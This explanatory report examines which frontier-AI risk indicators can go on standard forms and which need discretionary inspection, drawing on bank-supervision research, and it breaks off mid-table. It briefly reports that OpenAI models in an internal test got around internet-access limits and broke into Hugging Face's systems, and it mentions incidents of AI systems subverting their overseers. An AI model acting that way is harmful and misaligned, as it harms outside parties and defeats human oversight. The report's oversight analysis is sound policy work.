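# Which frontier AI risk indicators can be standardized and which need discretionary inspection

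## What do regulators need to know about AI developers, and how can they learn it?

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) estimates that the United States has five to ten such firms and that producing one system costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. The models answer questions, write software and, increasingly, work as agents that carry out long tasks on a computer with little human help.

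Overseers worry most that someone could use a model to mount a large cyberattack or build a biological weapon, or that a developer could lose control of a model, for instance because it deceives the people who train it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), names both risks and adds serious economic disruption. In mid-2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan still described most of this as something that might come soon. Sixteen months later, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Trust but Verify* that risks once hypothetical had become documented concerns. Charnock, Williams and colleagues describe the most notable case in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). During an internal test, OpenAI models got around the limits on their internet access and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

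Until recently, outsiders mostly tested a model in its final form, shortly before release. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), such a test could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behavior, adds that many risks depend as much on the procedures and norms around a model as on the model itself. A regulator therefore needs facts about the company as well as its products, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where a model runs and how staff respond to what the monitoring finds.

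The developer has nearly all of these facts. Its staff choose the training data, see new abilities first, and may use a model in their own work long before the public hears of it. Outside testers have typically worked through an API, which lets them send a model questions and read its answers. Charnock and colleagues point out that this reveals little about the systems in which the company builds and runs the model. Companies also employ much of the expertise, and they can pay far more than a government agency can. Publication will not close the gap, because some of the relevant material would help attackers or competitors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of what is too commercially sensitive to share. Ball and Ramakrishnan see giving policymakers and the public a better view of the risks as the chief task of frontier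 regulation, at least for now.

### Forms and inspectors

A risk indicator is any fact about a developer or its models that helps an overseer judge how likely serious harm is. A government can collect such facts in two ways.

Under standardized reporting, every company fills in the same fields, defined in the same way. If each developer files a quarterly figure for the computing it used in training, for example, an official can compare the companies and see whose figure has doubled since spring without speaking to anyone.

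Under discretionary inspection, the inspector chooses what to ask for, whom to question and what to pursue. Suppose she learns that a company released a model after a worrying test result. She asks the manager who approved the release how they became comfortable with that decision. In an essay on the supervision of AI companies, Michael Bennett borrows a question like this from research on bank supervisors. No standard form would include it, and the inspector's next question depends on the answer. A quarterly figure is hard information, meaning that it can be passed from one person to another without changing its meaning. The manager's answer is soft information because its meaning depends on context and on the judgment of the person who heard it.

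A standardized form is cheaper than an inspection, and a company knows in advance what it has to supply. But someone has to decide beforehand which facts will matter, and Bennett warns that predictable reporting is easier to game because a company can optimize the reported items while ignoring their purpose. He says he does not know whether anything besides the amount of money at stake makes AI especially prone to this. An inspector can change the questions, which makes gaming harder, but she can also use that discretion badly.

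### Supervision

Regulators of banks and nuclear plants use both methods together. This approach, called supervision, combines broad rights to information with discretion over how to use them. Peter Wills's *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* traces the idea to bank regulation, where officials may review internal documents, interview employees at all levels and evaluate new products before they reach the market.

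Wills describes how supervision would work for AI. A statute would forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submitted to supervision. The developer would first file regular reports on its activities, safety measures and test results. Supervisors could then request more information about any system or practice that concerned them, sit in on internal meetings and read the documentation on what a model can do. At first, they might do little more than spread good safety practices from one developer to the next. If they found serious risks, they could delay a release, require changes to a system or, in extreme cases, revoke a license.

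Supervision suits a technology that changes fast and that the industry understands better than the state does, because supervisors can adjust as they learn, while rules written in advance soon fail to serve their purpose. Wills acknowledges the drawbacks. Officials may become too deferential to an industry that can offer them much higher salaries, or they may act arbitrarily. Companies may not know how to comply. A government office that holds developers' secrets also becomes a target for hackers.

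*Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* recommends supervision only where no other kind of regulation can meet the objective, the objective outweighs the danger of giving officials discretion, and supervision could actually succeed. The paper applies this test to whole industries and concludes that frontier AI passes. It seems natural to apply the same test to single indicators. If the government can learn what it needs to know about security from a form, for example, then the first condition gives no reason to send an inspector for the same information.

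Bennett mostly explains how financial supervisors combine different kinds of oversight. In off-site work, staff review submitted reports and public information. In on-site work, which may be done remotely despite the name, they seek out private information. Large banks submit daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports, and supervisory staff spend most of their time reading them. They supplement this constant light monitoring with occasional deep examinations of a single topic. The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, first checks whether a bank has sound processes for identifying and managing its risks. Its examiners go into the underlying data when the question is especially important or when they suspect that the bank's own summary was inadequate. Bennett suggests that applying this approach to AI would mean auditing a developer's risk management first and going deeper where needed,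 for example by trying to replicate a surprising safety test.

Reports and examinations depend on each other. Reports help examiners decide where to focus their limited time, and examinations test whether the reports can be trusted. Even with both, a supervisor always relies to some extent on the company's own account, because there is far too much material to read in full and the company's staff decide how to organize it.

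This kind of attention is expensive. By Bennett's figures, the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 people exclusively to each of the eight largest bank holding companies in 2014. There are few enough frontier AI companies that something similar would be affordable. But banking and nuclear power have widely accepted measures of risk, such as the estimated frequency of damage to a reactor's core, while there is no agreed measure of how safe an AI model is. Bennett takes this as a reason for more flexibility, but it also gives inspectors less to hold a company to when they disagree with its managers.

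At least one current proposal combines routine disclosure with discretionary inspection. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) would have developers file disclosures every quarter, and after any material change, on AI R&D automation, meaning the share of AI research and engineering that AI systems do in place of people. The government could also direct accredited private verifiers to examine a company for cause.

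### Seven candidate indicators

Seven indicators come up again and again as things an overseer might want to know:

- training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that went into training a model;
- model inventories, lists of the models a company has, with set facts about each;
- security controls, the measures that protect models and research secrets from theft and tampering;
- internal deployment, a developer's use of its own models in its research and operations, whether or not it also releases them;
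- emerging capabilities, things that a new model can do and earlier ones could not;
- safety culture, the shared habits and priorities that decide how an organization treats safety when it conflicts with other goals;
- decision-making quality, or how well the people in charge weigh the evidence before they train, release or hold back a model.

Each indicator needs to be tested separately to see whether it suits a standard form. Operations, models and controls are usually presumed to suit one because they can be counted or ticked off. Culture and judgment are presumed not to because they can't be counted, and internal use and new capabilities because they change too quickly for anyone to fix the fields in advance. But Ball and Ramakrishnan found several unsettled questions about what counts as training compute, so a quantity that looks countable may still be hard to standardize. Agents working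 inside a company also leave logs that a computer can tally, so some internal use can be counted.

### The rules in December 2026

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, was the first American law on frontier AI safety and took effect on January 1, 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists its main duties: the most advanced developers must publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, share their assessments of catastrophic risk (including risk from internal use) and report critical safety incidents. Large developers must also update their frameworks every year (ZwillGen, 2025). This reporting is only loosely standardized, because each company describes its own practices in its own framework. The law also protects whistleblowers, who can reveal information that no company would volunteer.

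New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. New York's RAISE Act also relies on disclosure. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring both disclosure and audits. Large developers must "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance", as quoted by Charnock and colleagues. The audit is fairly narrow, however, because it checks whether the company has met the duties in this statute.

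The European Union's AI Act also combines the two. Developers of general-purpose models can sign a Code of Practice that explains how to comply. Signatories must provide written documentation and have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models. The evaluators' job is to examine the model, not to question managers about their decisions.

At the federal level in the United States, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the Accord's four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of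 them. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports the dates the companies agreed on in December. Each company is to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls by December 31, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027. The Accord thus relies on private inspection, with the findings going to the company's own board. It is voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

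### Evaluators inside the companies

The closest thing to discretionary inspection at frontier developers is the embedded assessment, in which independent evaluators review a developer with employee-like access to its systems, staff and documents. This is also private and voluntary. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting such evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised the same access at his company. Both companies had already hosted short assessments with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. In October Anthropic began giving a METR team this access, with the stated aim of helping evaluators understand a company's systems as well as the company does. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced assessments with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

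How much discretion OpenAI's assessors have is disputed. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that their scopes are very narrow, that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

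The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is glad that the program exists and thinks the partners are credible, but he concludes that it falls short of Altman's promise. The terms he quotes partly support his conclusion. METR may set its own priorities, but only within one selected training run. Apollo may not publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can report OpenAI's refusal to attest, which is a real safeguard, but the rule still most restricts soft information, which is what evaluators go inside a company to get.

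Amodei now wants this kind of access written into law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes principles for AI legislation. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the first three as required risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators with employee-like access.

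## What makes an indicator suitable for a standard form?

California's legislators explained in SB 53 itself why they wanted developers to report. In findings that *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset of safety rules, reproduces, they acknowledged that the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, but objected that not all of this reporting is consistent or sufficient. They called for reporting that is mandatory, "standardized, and objective". A legislature can demand this for any fact it likes, but it will only get it for some. Five questions help to tell which:

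1. Can the regulator define the item so that two companies count the same thing?
2. Can an outsider check the answer against records?
3. Can an official compare the answers across companies?
4. Will the definition last for several reporting rounds?
5. Does the item still track the risk once companies know that the regulator is watching it?

Some failures matter more than others. Without a shared definition, or without records, a form only collects opinions. A figure that officials can't compare across companies may still show changes within one company. A definition that soon goes out of date makes the form harder to maintain, but not useless. A figure that companies can easily improve may be worth collecting as long as nobody rewards them for improving it.

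### Hard and soft information

When large American banks bought small ones in the 1990s, they tended to cut lending to small businesses, even though the loans they dropped were profitable on average. Stein (2000), in *Information Production and Capital Allocation*, traced this to soft information, which he defines as information that only the person who produced it can directly verify. A loan officer who has worked with the president of a small company may come to believe that she is honest, prudent and hardworking. He can write this in a report, but his superiors have no way to tell a true report from a flattering one. A mortgage application is different because the bank relies on tax returns, and anyone at headquarters can read the same return and find the same income. Stein takes the idea of soft information from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who wrote in 1945 about knowledge that cannot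 enter into statistics.

By this definition, expressing an indicator as a number does not make it a hard indicator. A regulator could ask every developer to rate, from one to five, how well its managers listen to the safety team. But an official could not check the ratings, and one company's four might describe the same situation as another's two.

Stein's main argument is that an organization's structure affects what its people bother to find out. Suppose the loan officer spends months learning which firms in Little Rock deserve credit. If he runs his own small bank, he can lend on what he has learned. But if he works for a large bank, headquarters may decide that prospects are better in Tulsa and move the money there. He cannot prove that his borrowers are good, so his research is wasted, and because he expects this, he does less of it. When he has hard information, he can send proof up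 the hierarchy and win more money for his office, so he researches harder than he would at his own bank. And if he can harden soft information by documenting it, he will spend too much time writing reports and too little learning things that are difficult to document.

Stein was writing about banks that allocate capital, but his point about wasted effort also applies to regulators. An inspector whose agency acts only on what she can document has little reason to look for anything else. An agency that wants soft information therefore has to let its inspectors act on it, at least by ordering a closer look. Stein also noted that credit scoring was already turning some soft information about small businesses into hard information, so the line between the two can move.

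Even events that everyone regards as facts may lack a common definition. *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) compares public collections of AI incidents and finds that they verify and classify cases differently. One, AIID, relies on people to pick cases from media reports, while another, AIAAIC, concentrates on the impact of algorithms. No standard method exists for rating how severe an incident was or for identifying its cause. So if one developer reports three serious incidents in a quarter and another reports thirty, the second may be more dangerous, or it may have better monitoring and a lower bar for "serious". The framework recommends common thresholds based on the severity of harm, which would give developers the same bar, but a company that monitors more closely would still report more incidents.

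### The cost of deciding in advance

A regulator that uses a form must decide what to ask before it sees any answers. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow 1992) analyzes a similar choice in law, between rules, whose content is set before people act, and standards, whose content is set afterwards. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule. A ban on driving too fast is a standard, because a court decides later what was too fast. Someone must study the road and choose a number to write the rule, but then every driver and police officer can read it on the sign. The standard takes little work to write, but drivers, officers and judges must work out what it means each time it matters. A rule therefore saves work overall when the same situation comes up often.

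A reporting form resembles a rule, and an inspection resembles a standard. Suppose, for illustration, that a form costs 100 to design and 1 per use, while case-by-case judgment costs 10 to set up and 5 per use. Six developers that report every quarter make 24 uses a year, so the form costs 100 + 24 = 124 and is slightly cheaper than judgment, which costs 10 + (24 × 5) = 130. But if developers change how they build models and the regulator has to rewrite the indicator's definition after six months, the form will have been used only 12 times and will have cost 112, against 70 for judgment.

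| How long the definition lasts | Uses | Cost of the form | Cost of judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 12 | 112 | 70 |
| One year | 24 | 124 | 130 |
| Two years | 48 | 148 | 250 |

The form becomes cheaper once 100 + n is less than 10 + 5n, where n is the number of uses, which happens after 22.5 uses. With six developers, the definition therefore has to stay nearly unchanged for four quarterly rounds. Even a small revision costing 7 in the middle of the first year would make the form more expensive for that year.

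In an industry with a thousand companies, the same form would require fewer resources than inspection within the first quarter (1,100 against 5,010). Frontier AI has so few developers that the form would be used far less often, so whether it saves resources depends on how long its definition lasts. If the regulator asked for monthly reports, six developers would use the form 36 times in six months, and it would require fewer resources than inspection (136 against 190) even if its definition lasted only those six months. But twelve reports a year rarely contain three times as much new information as four. The comparison also assumes that the two methods produce equally useful information, which is untrue for many indicators.

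Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, apply this trade-off to the safety duties of frontier developers. Specific rules give companies more certainty and are easier to enforce, but they can quickly go out of date and encourage box-ticking. High-level principles, such as a duty to keep systems safe and secure, adapt better but are harder to enforce. Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles, having regulators and third parties closely monitor how developers follow them, and becoming more rule-based over time. They consider nine safety practices separately and accept that some requirements could be rules from the start.

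Schuett and colleagues rest their case on several assumptions, and they concede that anyone who rejects these may prefer more rules. Two of the assumptions are in some tension. They assume that regulators have limited expertise, but also that regulators are better placed to judge whether a company's practices are adequate than to set detailed rules. This may well be true, since it is often easier to spot a bad answer than to write a good question. But an agency that knows too little to define "serious incident" may also know too little to tell whether a company handled one well. Schuett and colleagues therefore want governments to build up regulatory capacity urgently. Until then, the judgment that costs 5 per use in the example may be rather poor.

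### What companies do with a known question

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains why measuring one part of a job can damage the rest of it. It begins with a dispute about paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, but critics expect them to drop whatever the test leaves out, such as curiosity, creative thinking, and skill in speaking and writing.

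Holmstrom and Milgrom show why the critics could be right with the example of a homeowner who hires a contractor. She can measure whether he finishes on time but not how much care he takes, and a job done without any care is worth nothing to her. The contractor doesn't mind working a certain number of hours, and he can divide them between speed and care as he likes. If she offers a bonus for finishing on time, only the hours he spends on speed earn him extra money, so he spends them all on speed and the job becomes worthless. If she penalizes speed instead, he stops bothering with it and works less overall. If she pays a fixed fee, he has no reason to prefer one use of his hours to another, so he is willing to divide them as she asks. The best bonus is therefore zero, even though she cares about punctuality and can measure it.

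This result depends on strong assumptions, above all that speed and care compete for the same hours. Holmstrom and Milgrom also give a more general formula. For a worker who doesn't mind risk and does some of both tasks, the best reward for the measured task is

reward = B₁ − k × B₂

Here B₁ is the value of a little more measured work, B₂ is the value of a little more unmeasured work, and k is the amount of unmeasured work that the worker drops for each extra unit of measured work. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that B₁ and B₂ are both 10. The best reward is 5 if the worker drops half a unit of unmeasured work for each extra measured unit, and 0 if he drops a whole unit. If the measured work instead makes the unmeasured work easier, so that k is −0.5, the best reward rises to 15.

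Before adding a field to a form, a regulator should ask whether the work it encourages would take time away from work the form doesn't measure. A field that encourages developers to keep complete logs of what their AI agents do probably helps, because they can use the same logs for reporting and for investigating accidents. But if a field rewards the number of safety tests, researchers may spend their time running and writing up easy tests instead of inventing harder ones.

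Although a regulator does not pay developers, faster approval or fewer inspections in return for good figures would work much like a bonus. Disclosure can also give developers a reason to improve their figures, even if the regulator offers no reward. *The Real Costs of Financial Efficiency When Some Information Is Soft* presents a model in which a company discloses more hard information, such as its earnings. Investors know more in total, and the company can raise money more cheaply. But its manager now has a stronger reason to raise earnings by cutting intangible investment, which leaves the company worse run. This result is theoretical, and the strength of the effect among AI developers is unknown.

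Goodhart's law is a broader warning that a regularity in data is likely to break down once people rely on it "for control purposes", as the economist Charles Goodhart put it (quoted in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018). *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) stresses that the regularity can be real and still depend on the institutions in place when the data were collected.

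Imagine a regulator notices that companies that run many safety tests have few accidents. The link is real, because careful companies happen to run many tests. The regulator then begins to favor companies with high test counts, and careless companies respond by running hundreds of short, easy tests. Every count on the form is accurate and higher than before, but accidents are as common as ever, and the regulator can no longer tell careful companies from careless ones.

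*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) mentions a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing to operate on sick patients. His figures are accurate, so an auditor who checked them against hospital records would find nothing wrong. But checking that a figure is accurate doesn't show whether it still tracks the risk. To judge that, it helps to work out the easiest way for a company to improve the figure. If that is to reduce the risk, the indicator will probably keep tracking the risk when companies try to improve it, but if it is to turn away sick patients or run trivial tests, it probably won't.

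### A clear case on each side

The number of chip-hours a developer used last quarter suits a standard form. One AI chip running for one hour makes one chip-hour, and the regulator has to settle only a few details, such as whether to count a chip that the company has reserved but left idle. An official can check the total against the logs from the developer's scheduling software and, if the developer rents its chips, against the cloud provider's invoices. To compare companies, the official also needs to know the type of chip, since newer ones do more arithmetic in an hour. The form needs another line when a new generation of chips comes out, but the definition of a chip-hour stays the same.

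A developer that wants to report fewer chip-hours must use fewer chips, move the work to a partner, or report a false figure that its cloud provider can contradict. The regulator can require the developer to include work done by partners. Chip-hours are therefore a dependable measure of how much computing a company does, but they are not a good measure of danger, because a company can use most of them to answer customers' questions with a fairly harmless model. An official who sees the figure double can ask what the computing was for.

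A form could ask whether a company's decision to release its latest model was sound, but every company would answer yes. It is also unclear which decision the regulator should examine. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that a release may be the last of hundreds of decisions, and that earlier ones, such as which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor, may have made it inevitable. Records of these decisions contain what the people involved chose to write down. An official cannot rank companies by how much evidence each one gathered, because a company that releases a weak model after a week of tests may have decided better than one that releases a powerful model after three months of tests. Evidence that would have been enough last year may not be enough for a model with new abilities. If the regulator asked for signs of a sound decision, such as a written objection in the file,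 companies could make sure that every file contained a mild objection.

### Indicators that split

Few indicators are this clear, and even the release decision has parts that belong on a form. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that a company write a record before acting on any consequential decision. The record would cover who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who decided, and whether anyone could still stop or undo it. The company would later add what happened.

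Some facts about how a company makes decisions are easy to standardize. A regulator can ask who made each decision and when, and how many decisions were challenged, changed as a result, or stopped. A reviewer has to judge whether the people in charge disclosed the evidence, admitted what they were unsure of, answered warnings in writing, and refrained from retaliating against critics. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a failure that falls between the two. A company may log a genuine objection only after it has made the decision, so the record shows dissent that could not have changed anything. An automatic time stamp would catch this unless the company had informally settled the matter before the recorded decision.

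They also warn against treating the number of stops as a score, and think the number of decisions that changed after a challenge is the most informative about control. That is probably right as long as nobody rewards a high number. If regulators did, a company could arrange minor objections and accept them. An inspector could detect this by using the count to find the objections and reading ten of them.

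Incident reporting can also be only partly standardized. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests several figures that companies might report to governments in confidence, possibly as industry-wide totals. One is the number of incidents in which an AI system subverts the people or controls overseeing it. A form can record the date, the model, the time until someone noticed, and whether the model reached any outside system. But someone must first decide whether an event was subversion or an ordinary software fault, and a company that classifies ambiguous events as faults will have fewer incidents to report. Inspectors would therefore need to read the records of some events that the company did not count.

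Another suggested figure is the use of AI in high-stakes decisions. Software can count how often employees consulted a model, but people must judge which decisions were high-stakes and whether anyone seriously considered overruling the model. The distribution of computing across uses is easier to standardize, more like chip-hours, provided that all companies sort their work into the same categories. In each case, the regulator must decide how to classify the activity before it can standardize the count. It can write the classification down as a rule if the rule will last. Otherwise, it needs someone to check a sample of the company's classifications.

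### Can companies game inspectors too?

Companies can mislead inspectors too. Managers can rehearse their staff, choose which documents to show first, and win inspectors over with hospitality. A company has more reason to polish its account when an inspector will decide after hearing it than when a fixed rule leaves little to argue about. Inspectors may also judge similar evidence differently, as *Noisy Experts?* (Agarwal, Morais and colleagues, 2024) found among American bank examiners. A company might then get a good result because of the inspector it happened to be assigned.

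The best reply is that unpredictable questions are harder to prepare for. Suppose a developer has 100 safety practices and neglects 20 (these numbers are also invented). If a form covers five practices and the developer knows which, it can keep those five in order and the form won't reveal the neglect. If an inspector picks five at random, she has about a 68 percent chance of picking at least one neglected practice, which she can then ask more about. The developer can't shift effort away from the practices she won't check, because it doesn't know which those will be. It could rehearse a false story about each of the 20, but keeping the stories consistent with one another and with the records would at some point be harder than doing the work.

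This reply holds only if the inspector knows enough to recognize neglect and her questions are hard to predict. If she brings the same list every quarter, her inspection works like a standard form, only more slowly. Access rules can also make questions predictable. OpenAI's pre-approved list of employees, for example, lets the company know in advance where Apollo will direct some of its questions. And real inspectors seldom choose at random. They follow their suspicions, so they should find more than 68 percent if those suspicions are well informed, and will find less if the company has learned to steer them.

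## What do inspectors find that reported figures miss?

American banks have filed standard reports and received government examiners since the nineteenth century, and nuclear power plants are overseen in a similar way. Researchers can therefore compare the reported figures with the inspectors' conclusions, and both with what happened next. The evidence on banks is much richer, because there are thousands of banks and hundreds have failed.

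### Can the accounts predict the examiner's verdict?

After examining a bank holding company (a company that owns one or more banks), the Federal Reserve usually rates it from 1 (strong) to 5 (unsatisfactory). If the company's accounts were always enough to work out the rating, there would be little point in sending examiners. In *Bank Supervision as Information Production*, Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues (2026) tested how closely the rating can be predicted from the accounts, using confidential records of 25,245 examinations of 2,593 holding companies between 2005 and 2023.

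They began with a formula that predicts each rating. Its basic version uses the company's previous rating, its size, its profits, and its equity, securities and loans as shares of its assets. They then rounded the prediction to a whole grade and compared it with the examiner's rating. For example, a prediction of 2.3 rounds to 2, so an examiner who gave a 3 was one grade tougher than predicted.

Beyhaghi and colleagues say in their summary that the formula explains 70 to 80 percent of the variation in ratings, although the versions they report in detail explain 68 to 73 percent. These percentages are based on squared differences among ratings. The formula predicts the exact rating more often than they might suggest, at least 78 percent of the time, because the average gap between the predicted and actual rating is 0.219 of a grade and every gap is a whole number. Many of these matches are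 easy, because 57 percent of all ratings are 2s.

Asking for more figures barely helps. For publicly traded companies, the researchers raised the number of facts from 6 to 34 by adding details about the loans and the share price, but the variation explained rose only from 68 to 71 percent.

The result still overstates how much the accounts alone can predict, because the best predictor by far is the previous rating, which an examiner gave. Suppose an examiner learned in 2010 that a company's board was ignoring its risk managers, and so gave the company a 3 instead of a 2. In 2011, the formula counts that 3 as observable data and predicts a rating about 0.68 of a grade worse than it otherwise would. Its predictions therefore rely partly on soft information from earlier visits. A regulator that had only ever collected reports would do worse than 70 percent, perhaps much worse.

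Beyhaghi and colleagues found that examiners stray more from the formula where they can learn more, whereas examiners who were simply erratic should stray about equally often everywhere. The average gap was 0.033 of a grade larger when the examiner's office was near the bank than when it was over 50 miles away, and 0.027 larger when examiners worked on site. It was also 0.042 larger for privately held companies than for listed ones, which investors and analysts already know a lot about.

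That last effect is very small, at about 27 extra one-grade disagreements per thousand examinations. Nearly all of it comes from privately held companies, where an on-site visit widened the gap by about 0.043, while at listed companies it made almost no difference. When the researchers looked only at cases where a company had changed examiners, the effect of distance remained, but the on-site effect shrank to 0.003, which is indistinguishable from zero. They suggest that too few of these companies also switched between on-site and off-site examinations for the comparison to detect an effect. That may be right, but the evidence for on-site work is still rather thin.

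A more basic problem is that a larger gap shows only that the examiner disagreed with the formula, not that she was right. After a week at a bank, she may disagree because she found reckless lending or because she came to like the bank's president.

Beyhaghi and colleagues answer that the disagreements have real effects. In the year after a rating one grade tougher than predicted, a company's assets were about 5.9 percent smaller, it lent a smaller share of them, and it held more capital (the owners' money that absorbs losses). This was still true after the researchers accounted for some examiners always being tough. But a bad rating brings restrictions and extra scrutiny, so a bank has reason to cut back whether or not it deserved the rating. Testing whether the examiners found real problems requires an outcome that the rating itself could not have changed.

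### The luck of the examiner

Agarwal and colleagues found such an outcome after measuring how much examiners disagree. They studied 13,020 examinations of individual banks, led by 2,272 examiners, between 1998 and early 2020. Regulators rotate examiners among the banks of a state, so strict and lenient examiners should see equally sound banks over time. If an examiner keeps giving worse ratings than expected from the banks' accounts, the likely cause is the examiner. The researchers also checked that strict examiners were not assigned weaker banks.

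Individual banks, like holding companies, get ratings from 1 to 5, and anything worse than a 2 is unsatisfactory. Agarwal and colleagues estimate by simulation that a bank that would otherwise receive a 2 has a 4.2 percent chance at each examination of an unsatisfactory rating because of who examines it. It also has a 5 percent chance of an undeserved 1. These chances are large compared with the 6.7 percent chance that a bank rated 2 moves to a 3 at its next examination for any reason. If the bank drew a new examiner each year, its chance of at least one undeserved bad rating in ten years would be 1 − 0.958¹⁰, or about 35 percent.

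A bank whose rating was one grade worse only because its examiner was strict raised its capital ratio within a year by an amount equal to 24 percent of the typical bank's ratio. Its loan growth fell by nearly ten percentage points. These effects lasted two or three years. Lenient examiners elsewhere don't offset the harm, because one bank then lends too little while another takes too much risk. In states where ratings were harder to predict, banks also held more capital and lent more cautiously, apparently to prepare for an unlucky rating.

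A bank may stay honest because it doesn't know which loans an examiner will check, but uncertainty about how strictly she will judge them only makes it more cautious in general. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the agency also doesn't control this uncertainty about strictness, because it comes from the individual examiner.

Much of the disagreement comes from how examiners combine their grades. They grade six components of a bank's condition (capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk) and then choose an overall rating without a fixed formula. On average, the management grade carries 49 percent of the weight, while capital carries only 12 percent. Management is also one of the hardest components to predict from the bank's accounts. In the strictest quarter of ratings, management carried 37 percent more weight than in the most lenient quarter, so two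 examiners could give a bank the same six grades but different overall ratings.

Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in March 2023, shows how much the weights can matter. According to Agarwal and colleagues, its examiners had given it a 3 for management and a 2 for everything else. If w is the weight on management, the overall rating works out as

3w + 2(1 − w) = 2 + w

With the average weight of 49 percent, the bank's overall score is 2.49, which rounds to a satisfactory 2. With the 56 percent weight that examiners have used since the 2008 financial crisis, it is 2.56, which rounds to an unsatisfactory 3. By this account, the bank received a 3, so the least measurable of the six grades was the only one that showed a problem.

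### Do examiners see something real?

A bank made its existing loans before the examiner arrived, so her rating can hardly affect how many of them go bad in the next three months. Agarwal and colleagues found that more of these loans went bad when examiners were harsher than the accounts suggested. The examiners' ratings also predicted both loan trouble and the next year's rating better than a simple formula based on the accounts. Unlike the banks' reactions, these results are good evidence that examiners notice things the figures miss.

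The researchers deliberately used a simple formula. They did not try advanced machine learning, because it was improving so quickly that the result would soon have been outdated. Their finding is therefore weak evidence of how well a current AI model would do with the same accounts.

The evidence also doesn't support giving examiners as much freedom as possible. Those who strayed furthest from the formula predicted no better than those who stayed close to it, so their extra freedom only produced disagreement. Agarwal and colleagues then tested a compromise that kept the examiners' six grades but combined them with fixed weights, which cut the weight on management to 29 percent. The new ratings predicted loan trouble slightly better than the real ones did, but predicted the next year's rating slightly worse. The researchers call the comparison ambiguous and suspect that the real ratings had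 an unfair advantage in the second test, because the next examiner may start from the old rating.

This compromise is attractive because it restricts the examiner only at the last step. She still decides what to look at and what she thinks of the managers, but not how much that opinion counts. It would have failed at Silicon Valley Bank, though. With a weight of 29 percent on management, the bank's rating would have been 2.29, a comfortable 2. Fixed weights can miss problems that the outcome used to choose them doesn't reflect, and a test based on bad loans would not detect the bank's trouble, which came from bonds that had lost value and depositors who fled.

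### More numbers, or better judgment?

If examiners' assessments are more accurate than those based on reported accounts alone, there are two possible reasons. Examiners may see more numbers, in which case a regulator could add those numbers to the reporting form instead of sending examiners. Or they may interpret the information better. Modern ratings combine the two, but some very old examination reports separate them.

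*Monitoring and Discipline provided by Bank Examiners and the Panic of 1893* (Calomiris and Carlson, 2017) draws on examiners' reports on 205 national banks in the American South and West. In 1892, 41 examiners covered nearly 3,800 national banks, and a visit typically took only two days. On their form, examiners recorded facts that anyone could have copied down, such as how often the board met, whether the president had posted a bond against fraud, and what share of the loans met a legal definition of "bad". They also gave opinions, such as whether the officers were "capable, prudent, and of good reputation", and ended by estimating the bank's likely losses on its assets.

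Calomiris and Carlson first measured how much of this estimate they could predict from public information, mainly the bank's location and the balance sheet it had to publish in a newspaper. This information explained more than a third of the variation in the estimates. They then used the private figures on the examiner's form to explain some of what was left, and attributed the remainder to the examiner's judgment.

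The Panic of 1893, one of the worst of the era, came soon afterwards, and 58 of the 205 banks failed, liquidated or suspended business. All three parts of the estimate were useful, but for different things. The table shows what happened when each part was one standard deviation higher, a typical amount of variation for that part.

| Part of the loss estimate | Change in the chance of closing | Change in the growth of retained profits, for survivors |
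|---|---|---|
| Public information | +16 points | −28 points |
| Private figures on the form | little predictive power | −18 points |
| Examiner's judgment | +10 points | −28 points |

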